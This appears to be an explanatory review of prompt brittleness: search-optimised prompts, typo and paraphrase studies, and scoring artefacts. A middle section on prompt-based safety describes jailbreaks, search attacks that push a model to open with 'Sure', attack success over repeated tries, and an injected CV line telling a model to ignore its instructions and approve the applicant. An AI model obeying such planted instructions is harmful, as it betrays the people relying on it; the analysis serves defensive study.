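# How robust optimised prompts are to input noise and adversarial attack, and the question of prompt brittleness

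## What an optimised prompt is and what it means for one to be robust

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most people and firms that use a model cannot change its weights, so they change the text to get different behaviour. More and more of that text comes from search programs that try many wordings and keep the one with the best score. Researchers who study prompt robustness ask whether a prompt that works will still work after a typo, on different data, or when a user tries to make it fail.

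Wording can steer a model with fixed weights because the model computes the next token from the whole prompt. Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, describe how a prompt that lists a few solved examples can get a model to perform a new task with no update to its parameters. They also describe prompt brittleness, in which variations in a prompt's form, often ones that no human would expect to matter, can change the output dramatically. They compare the model to a fuzzy database and the prompt to a query, where a slightly different query can return something else entirely. They found little theory to explain why one phrasing scores better than another. Researchers usually test for brittleness by editing the prompt in ways that leave the right answer the same, such as adding a typo, an extra space or a paraphrase, and checking whether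 the output changes, which it often does on standard benchmarks.

### System prompts

In a finished product, the prompt combines text from several sources. In a shop's customer-service assistant, for example, the firm that builds it writes standing instructions, the customer types a message below them, and the software may add order records or web pages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the standing instructions a system prompt and gives an example that begins "You are a helpful financial assistant". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

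OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but nothing in how the models work enforces it, and OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rules. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model does not separate data from instructions; it only predicts the next token. In a database, a programmer can pass user input as a parameter that the engine will never execute as a command, but language models have no equivalent. The system prompt and a stranger's email arrive in one sequence, and the model has learned a tendency to give the system prompt precedence, which sometimes fails.

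### The search for the best prompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, give a clean definition of prompt optimisation. Take a task whose inputs x and correct outputs y follow a distribution P. Let r be a score that compares the model's output with y, and let Z be the set of prompts under consideration. The goal is the prompt

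p° = arg max over p in Z of E[ r( LLM(p, x), y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The optimised prompt is the one with the highest expected score. If the task is to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, the score r is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and the expected score is accuracy. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, so the search averages r over the available labelled examples.

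The formula holds the weights fixed and does not account for a misspelled x, a reworded p, or a person trying to break the system. The quantity is also an average, so two prompts with the same average can fail in different ways. One might mislabel a random tenth of the reviews, while another might mislabel every sarcastic review in a set where a tenth are sarcastic.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a good example of how a recent optimiser does the searching. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a crude seed prompt, a set of training tasks, a scoring rule and a budget of runs. The program reserves some of the tasks for choosing between prompts and scores the seed on them. Then it repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

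1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates (at first, only the seed).
2. Run the system with that prompt on a small batch of the other tasks, and record the inputs, the model's reasoning, the outputs and the scores, along with any written feedback from the scoring, such as a compiler error or a failed item on a rubric.
3. Hand the prompt and these records to a language model, which looks for the causes of the failures and writes a revised prompt.
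4. Run the revision on the same batch. If it beats its parent, add it to the pool and score it on the reserved tasks; if not, drop it.

The program finally returns the prompt with the best average on the reserved tasks.

If step 1 always picks the current best prompt to revise, the search tends to get stuck, because there may be no small change that improves a prompt that is good overall. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one reserved task, removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every task, and draws from the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which each does best. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule improved on the seed prompts by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

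The optimised prompts are detailed instructions in ordinary language. For a system that answers questions by searching documents twice, the seed prompt was a single line asking for a query, given a question and a summary. The optimised version explains the purpose of the second search, warns against paraphrasing the original question, and gives examples, such as searching for the population of the Madeira archipelago when the summary covers a small parish and the question concerns the wider region. The Madeira detail presumably came from a training example. An optimised prompt can contain details from its training data, which is one reason to question how well it will work on other data.

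GEPA works well on the data it was tuned for. It raised the average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks and used roughly 3,900 runs on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO scored higher on the sixth, the AIME mathematics competition, by 38 to 32.

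GEPA draws on two older families of methods, those in which models write prompts and those in which prompts evolve. *PRL* (2025) describes the main predecessors: APE has a model write many candidates and filters them by score, APO has a model criticise a prompt in words and searches among the rewrites, and EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts through selection, mutation and crossover. PRL itself uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write prompts for a second, frozen model. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) lists several related methods that treat each edit to a prompt as an action to reward. Gradient search over tokens needs access to the model's internals to estimate which replacement token would raise the score most, and the resulting prompt may be gibberish to a human reader. Soft-prompt methods such as prefix tuning, which *P3* (2025) counts among the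 traditional methods, learn vectors of numbers that replace the prompt's words, so nobody can proofread them.

### What can change after the search ends

Suppose the shop's system prompt contains the rule "never promise a refund without an order number." This is a guardrail, meaning a rule that a checker can judge as followed or broken. Three kinds of change could stop it from working.

A developer might edit the instruction p by changing "never" to "do not", adding a blank line, or inserting another rule above it. A customer might vary the input x by typing "refnd" or writing half the message in Spanish. The conditions under which the prompt was optimised might also change, for example if the shop moves from furniture into electronics or its supplier replaces the model. Li and colleagues call a change in the data a distribution shift, and measure its effect by comparing a prompt tuned on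 the old data with one tuned on the new data.

Robustness to changes in the prompt should be distinguished from robustness to changes in the input x, because different people control the two. If rewording the refund rule changes how the assistant behaves, the developer should retest after every edit. But customers cannot reword the rule, so the same finding is little evidence of what they can make the assistant do. Likewise, a prompt that works despite typos in x can still fail when a colleague tidies its punctuation.

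Agrawal and colleagues searched for the most damaging harmless-looking edit to p by running GEPA backwards. They rewarded low scores on past AIME problems, and required that the new prompt neither contradict the task nor leave out anything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt had trivia scattered through its instructions, such as that honey never spoils, the Nile is very long, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, averaged over five runs, fell from 76% to 10%. The researchers found that most responses ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting rule instead of a number. So the trivia seems to have damaged the formatting more than the mathematics, although the grader gives zero either way. The 10% score comes from the worst trivia the search could find, so it doesn't show how much stray facts usually harm a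 prompt.

### Safety that rests on a prompt

Developers also use prompts for safety. Prompt-level alignment means making a model behave safely and helpfully through its prompt, without changing its weights. NIST lists system prompts alongside training on human feedback as restrictions that attackers try to bypass. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that it had largely dealt with some child-safety shortfalls by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app while it worked on a fix in training.

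A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safety measures forbid. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, and the instruction is in material the model processes for the user. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in it telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. NIST uses the term more broadly to include attacks by the user, and calls the CV case indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses the term for malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The narrower use makes clear who is attacking whom.

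Search works for attackers as well as for developers. NIST describes attacks that use gradients or trial and error to find an input after which the model's reply opens with a word like "Sure", a sign that it is about to comply. Mathematically this is prompt optimisation with the roles swapped: p stays put, and the search runs over x for the input that makes the rule fail. A developer who wanted a guarantee against such an attacker would have to solve

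max over p in Z of min over x in A of s( LLM(p, x) ),

where A is the set of inputs the attacker can send and s is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it breaks. That is a much harder problem than maximising an average. The developer has to commit to a prompt first, and A is enormous. David C warns against filters that block known phrases for just this reason, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

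### Averages, worst cases and three hundred tries

Average performance is the expected score over ordinary inputs, or over random perturbations of them. Worst-case performance is the score under the most damaging perturbation in some allowed set. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that succeed, and it can vary greatly depending on what one counts.

Suppose each rewording of a demand has an independent 1% chance of getting the shop's assistant to break the refund rule. A customer who asks once will almost certainly fail. With the same prompt and model, someone who spends an evening trying 300 rewordings has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% after 69 rewordings. A developer can also miss the problem in testing, since 100 rewordings have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

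Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general version, in which every query has its own chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. Write q₁ to qₙ for these chances. The probability of at least one failure in n queries, which they call aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

They distinguish this from worst-query risk, the largest single q among the n queries, and from behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose q exceeds some threshold. Suppose one assistant breaks its rule very rarely whatever the wording, while another breaks it only when given one particular sentence, which works nearly every time. The first will fail occasionally once it has enough customers, and the second is safe until somebody finds the sentence and posts it online. Jones and colleagues point out that small tests are poor at catching either problem,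 because evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day.

The 95% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. Anthropic's Opus 5 card includes figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,130 injection attacks collected through a public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has figures from an earlier Gray Swan test on an older model. The last column below applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

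| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

More attempts raise the chance of at least one success in every row, but by less than the formula predicts. This is probably because some targets give way to many attacks and others to almost none, so further attempts on a resistant target mostly fail. Another test in the same card fits this explanation. An automated attacker, which Gray Swan's tool had optimised against earlier models, made 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. If every attempt had had the same chance of success,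 about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Both 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios are accurate attack success rates for the same experiment, but a reader who saw only one would get quite a different picture from a reader who saw only the other.

An attacker's chance of success per try can rise over repeated attempts, because someone who studies each refusal and adjusts the next message does better than someone who tries rewordings at random. Security researchers therefore distinguish static attacks, which use a fixed list of known attacks, from adaptive ones, in which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. Anthropic warns that good results on static lists can give a false sense of security.

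Tests with random typos and paraphrases therefore give fair evidence about ordinary use but weak evidence about what a determined attacker can do. This leaves three questions for the experiments. How much do small changes that preserve meaning alter a model's behaviour? Do prompts found by search still work when inputs are noisy, or when the data or the model changes? Where safety depends on a prompt, can jailbreaks that work against ordinary prompting also defeat that protection?

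## Typos, spacing and paraphrase on standard benchmarks: the Brittlebench study

Researchers noticed prompt brittleness soon after they began putting solved examples into prompts. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, shuffled the order of the same examples. Depending on the order, a model's performance ranged from close to the best then known to random guessing. A good order for one model did not carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a separate experiment from 2021 in which GPT-3's accuracy varied by tens of percentage points when only the order changed.

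Other groups changed the layout and wording of prompts. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that varies only choices that ought not to matter, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and reports the spread in scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and cites a later study of Llama-2-70B-chat in which the best and worst prompts were 45.48 points apart, with the worst scoring 9.38%. PromptRobust, a benchmark that Kaijie Zhu and colleagues built in 2023, tests adversarial edits to the instructions, from single characters to whole sentences. Word-level changes lowered performance most. Because the edits are adversarial, they are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary typing errors.

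In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on eleven classification tasks, for 11,000 predictions in all. Adding one space to the end of the prompt changed more than 500 predictions, but accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4% because almost as many answers became right as became wrong.

All of these models are several generations old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and also found a way to measure changes that cancel out in an average. The first version, from March, reported a largest drop in accuracy of about 12%. The version of 23 October 2026 raises that to about 21%. The closest match in its results is a drop of 21.6 points for a small open model when the researchers put quotation marks around the question.

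### Fifteen ways to alter a question

Brittlebench takes existing benchmarks and alters their questions in fifteen ways, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Changes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing stopwords ("the", "of"), spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words | 50% chance of a typo per word; 30% chance of a merge or split; 10% chance of a run of 1 to 10 spaces after any character |
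| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the text | Five characters at the start and end |
| Augmentation | An added persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase | One addition |
| Paraphrase | New words, new sentence structure, or free rewriting | GPT-4o rewrites the question once |

Most of these perturbations change the input x rather than the developer's instructions, so Brittlebench is better evidence about careless typing than about edits to a system prompt.

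The tests measure brittleness only if the right answer stays the same. Romanou and colleagues count an altered question as equivalent if the benchmark's answer is still correct and nothing needed to reach it is missing. They prevented the typo program from changing equations. Three expert annotators then read samples of the four riskiest changes (typos, missing stopwords, merged words and split words), taking 35 questions for each benchmark and type of change, and marked any that no longer led reliably to the same answer. They agreed with one another 89% of the time. GPT-5 applied the same test to 2,400 questions. The researchers also used a separate model to convert each question into a vector before and after the change. The average similarity between the vectors was 0.962 out of 1, though removing a single "not" may barely change such a score.

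The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen3 families. For the open-weight models, they took the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. They asked the commercial models to reply with a single letter.

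### Separating hard questions from fragile answers

A model that scores 80% under every wording may be getting the same questions right each time, or a different 80% each time. Its accuracy would look perfectly stable in both cases. To tell the two apart, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let D be the question and P the wording. Then

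Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

E_P[Y | D] is the share of wordings under which the model answers a given question correctly. The first term is the variance of that share across questions, which reflects differences in their difficulty. The second term is the variance in the result between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the sum of the two terms.

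Here is a small made-up example with four questions and four wordings.

| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share correct | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The model gets 9 of the 16 entries right, or 0.5625, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The last column averages 0.109, the part that comes from wording. The other 0.137 is the variance of the four shares and comes from difficulty. Brittleness is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. Questions 1 and 2 add nothing to it, because the model gets one right and the other wrong under every wording.

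Each altered wording in the example lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. Picking the worst wording separately for each question would lower it to 25%, because only question 1 is answered correctly under all four wordings. Brittlebench applies one kind of change to every question, so it does not measure this worst case.

In the real data, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than about a quarter in the commercial ones. The share also varies by benchmark, and is above half on MMLU and GPQA but lower on the other four. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once models know about the same amount, they still differ in how well they cope with odd formatting. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA guessing may be part of the explanation. If a model made a fresh guess for each of sixteen wordings, its brittleness score would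 be about 94%, even if it wasn't especially sensitive to typos. A high score can therefore also mean that the model doesn't know the answer.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The drops below are in percentage points, for prompts without solved examples. Each group's figure is the loss from its most damaging change, and the last column is the average of the four.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
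|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Claude's largest drop came from runs of spaces, and GPT-5's came from typos. The gap between the two models is less certain than it looks, because the 95% intervals are 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

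Padding barely affected the commercial models, and extra spaces slightly raised their scores. But adding quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, about the level of random guessing. Including solved examples in the prompt did not reliably prevent such drops in the open models. With examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points, more than the maximum drop in the study's headline result.

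Paraphrase did little harm to most models, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on reworded questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with natural rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points on all three kinds of paraphrase. The interval for its worst case runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the loss probably comes from a few of the benchmarks.

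Brittleness also affects which model looks best. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbouring models is enough to count, and some of the models have similar scores. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, leads Llama 3.1 70B by less than two points on the unaltered questions. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 against the original order (1 means no change). Spaces around punctuation changed the order little, with a correlation of 0.91.

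Combined changes lower accuracy more than single ones. Brittlebench applied pairs of changes to the MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B, and some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%. One change rarely offset the loss caused by another. The order also mattered, as adding typos before padding could give a different result from adding them after.

Scores fell most when models had to write their answer instead of choosing one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the question's broken spacing into their code, writing a variable as "numbe r", so the programs would not run, though Romanou and colleagues note that the intended logic was often still correct. Results were more mixed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1%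 to 20.5%, with no obvious corruption in its output to explain the fall, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's by 11.8 points.

### How well the figures hold up

The averages in the table use only the worst change in each group. Averaged over all fifteen changes, the drop is 1.5 points rather than 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 rather than 5.1 for GPT-5, and 4.7 rather than 11.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The lower figures are closer to the effect of a typical alteration, but a developer who doesn't know which kinds of alteration users will introduce should plan for something closer to the higher ones. Reporting the worst change also makes the word-level group look slightly worse than the others, because it has six changes to pick from and the others have three each.

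The typos are heavy as well. Each word has a 50% chance of being misspelt, a far higher rate than in most people's messages. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested five open models with simulated keyboard typos, varying the share of words affected. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words had an error and then fell, by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K once every word had one. By this measure, Brittlebench's default rate is well past the point where typos start to matter. Errors did more harm when several fell in the same word. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for generating such alterations, pairs rule-based typos with typos written by a language model, on the ground that the two may harm models differently.

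Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, and they acknowledge that one run cannot fully separate the effect of wording from chance variation between runs. Because their formula treats a model's answer to a given text as fixed, the share of variance they assign to wording is an upper bound. Hu and colleagues gave their models identical clean questions twice, with random sampling switched off, and 7.5% of the answers still changed because of how the software batches questions and adds up numbers. If that many of a model's answers switched between right and wrong when the questions were repeated, and the model scored 79% as Claude Opus 4.5 did, noise would make up about a fifth of its variance. That is not far below the quarter or so that Brittlebench assigns to wording in the commercial models. Claude's noise was probably smaller, since it only had to produce one letter, but Brittlebench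 has no repeated runs to confirm this. The same doubt applies to the GPT-3.5 experiment, where a stray space changed roughly 5% of the answers.

Random variation between repeated runs cannot explain all instability, though. *MAWILE* (2026) reports tests of LLM judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is correct or acceptable. On one dataset, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict in 0.3 to 0.4% of cases when given the same item again, and in 13.8 to 16.0% after a change that preserved the meaning. The variance split also misses some instability, because a model that moves from one wrong answer to another counts as unchanged.

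The March and October versions of Brittlebench give the same scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 but very different results for some open models. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the unaltered questions rose from 54.8% to 81.5%, and the accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost to the quotation-mark alteration rose from 2.6 points to 21.6. Something in how the researchers ran or scored the open models must have changed, and this affected the results more than most of the alterations did. Some researchers go further and argue that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring.

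GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, a faster and weaker setting than one would choose for hard questions. Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps on a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, by comparing direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on the original questions and on three of the most damaging word-level changes. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points. Reasoning raised accuracy overall but removed only about a seventh of the drop. A second model graded the written reasoning lower on the altered questions, so the typos seem to have harmed the reasoning as well as the answers.

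### Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 models

The mild effect of paraphrase in Brittlebench seems at odds with the results of another large study, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 23 models, from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, on questions rewritten in two ways. For the lexical version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and the same Llama model rearranged them, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones, without changing the vocabulary. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points and new syntax by 1.64. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

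A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the rewriting changed technical terms. In Kostić and colleagues' own example, an MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The lexical version changed the right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, and a psychology student might well stumble over the replacements too. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but it evidently didn't always do so, and they report no human check of the results.

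Their other benchmarks fit this reading. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, the rewriting program had to leave the answer unchanged. Synonyms lowered the score by 3.38 points and syntax changes by 2.72, on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases scored out of 50, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points. The most likely explanation is that ordinary rewording lowers scores by a few points at most, as it did for most models in Brittlebench, and that much of the 7.72-point loss comes from damaged technical terms.

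The two studies also seem to disagree about rankings because they measure different things. Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models and equals 1 if no pair changes order. On MMLU they got 0.98 for synonyms, which means that two or three of the 253 pairs swapped places. They call that ranking stable, but the rule behind the 63% figure would count it as changed. Most pairs are also too far apart in performance to swap, because the models range from tiny to very large. Rankings changed more on the other benchmarks. For new syntax, τ was 0.87 on both SQuAD and AMEGA, which means that 16 or 17 pairs swapped on each.

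Larger models were not consistently more robust. On MMLU, the loss from synonyms grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.84, while on SQuAD and AMEGA it shrank. The MMLU correlation depends heavily on the smallest models, whose original scores were too low to fall much. The 270-million-parameter model scored 13.3% on the original questions and did no worse on the rewritten ones. Models that scored above 50% all lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points. Brittlebench shows no clear trend either, as Qwen3 8B lost more on average than both the 4B and the 32B version.

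### Why a misspelt word costs more than an extra one

A typo changes the tokens a model reads. A common word such as "explains" may be a single familiar token, while "expkains" breaks into rare fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared typos with filler words such as "um" and "you know", which make a question longer but leave its other tokens intact. The study altered 10% of the words. Replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping adjacent letters lowered it to 56.9%. With fillers, accuracy was 84.0%.

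Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across their keyboard and speech errors. Accuracy fell less when more of a question's original tokens remained, with a correlation of 0.79. Adding new tokens beside the old ones reduced accuracy only slightly, which helps explain why duplicating a letter did less harm in their tests than replacing one.

The effect of a typo also depends on which token it hits. Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems, then put typos either in that sentence or in an equally long part that the solution needed. Typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered scores by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, while typos in the needed part lowered them by 21.0. On GSM8K, a typo in a number turned a correct answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for a typo elsewhere.

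That last result points to a flaw in the test. A typo in a number usually produces another valid number, which changes the problem's correct answer. Hu and colleagues therefore kept typos out of numbers, which may partly explain why their models tolerated errors in a tenth of the words and Zhu and colleagues' models did not. It can't be the whole explanation, since Zhu's models also lost 7 to 22 points on two common-sense benchmarks, PIQA and HellaSwag, where numbers matter much less.

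### Newer models

GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest OpenAI model in a published test of typos on standard benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues gave it 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with typos in 10% of the words. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off. With reasoning set to high, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, the largest loss from such errors of any model they tested. Swapped letters lowered accuracy less, by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on.

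Hu and colleagues found the opposite on open models, where letting a model reason removed almost all the harm from typos. The small benefit Brittlebench found for Claude falls in between. The results may conflict partly because of how the studies treat numbers, since reasoning can't recover a quantity that a typo has replaced. The GPT-5.4 result also rests on few questions, with the two settings differing by 23 correct answers out of 400 on the mistyped versions. For now there is no good basis for assuming that reasoning makes a model either robust to typos or more vulnerable to them.

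Tests of somewhat newer models as judges show that robustness still varies with the task. *MAWILE* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict in about 6% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, after alterations that kept the meaning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the more accurate judge, did so in about 12% of cases, and the much weaker Gemma 3 4B in under 3%. On two other datasets the order reversed, with DeepSeek the steadiest and Gemma the least steady. No typo or paraphrase tests of the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models appear to have been published yet, so it is unclear from public evidence whether the latest systems still lose several points when a question is badly typed.

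## Is prompt sensitivity a flaw in the models or in the scoring?

When a score drops after a harmless edit to the prompt, either the model has given a worse answer or the scorer has failed to recognise a good one. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from the scorer. They doubt that the models themselves are so sensitive, because developers train chat models on tasks phrased in many different ways. A reworded prompt may lead the model to give the same answer in a different form, which a rigid scorer then marks wrong.

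### How a scorer can create sensitivity

NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about novels and film scripts, usually scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. Let P be the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In Hua and colleagues' example, the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Only one of the two words in each phrase matches, so a completely correct answer scores 0.5.

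If three wordings of a prompt produce three forms of the same correct answer, an LLM judge that reads the question, the reference and the reply should accept all three.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Fifty years | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| It lasted for fifty years | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

By either of the first two measures the model looks very sensitive to wording, yet it has given the same answer three times.

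Multiple-choice tests often use a different shortcut, log-likelihood scoring, which ignores what the model would write. The scorer compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point are probably a poor guide to which option it would name.

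### Seven models and twelve templates

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice. For each benchmark, they wrote twelve templates with GPT-4o's help. The templates changed the instruction, the option labels or the requested reply format, but not the question. They then scored the models twice, once in the usual way and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

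The largest change was for Gemma 2 on the ARC-Challenge science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, but twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so this may be a typo for 0.017.) The best templates under log-likelihood scoring gave about the same accuracy as all twelve did with the judge, as one would expect if the log-likelihood scoring was at fault.

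Rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scorer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama and three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
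| SimpleQA | All seven | None available | 0.81 |

In a ranking of four models, the correlation is 0.8 if one pair of neighbours swaps places and 0.6 if two pairs do, so an average of 0.50 on GPQA means the ranking is still quite unstable. Adding the commercial models raises the average to 0.90, probably because they are so far ahead of the open models that no template can put an open model above them.

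Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were stable under both methods. Its usual scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether two formulas are equivalent, so it accepts a right answer in most of the forms a model might use. This supports Hua and colleagues' explanation, because it suggests that a careful program can do as well as a judge.

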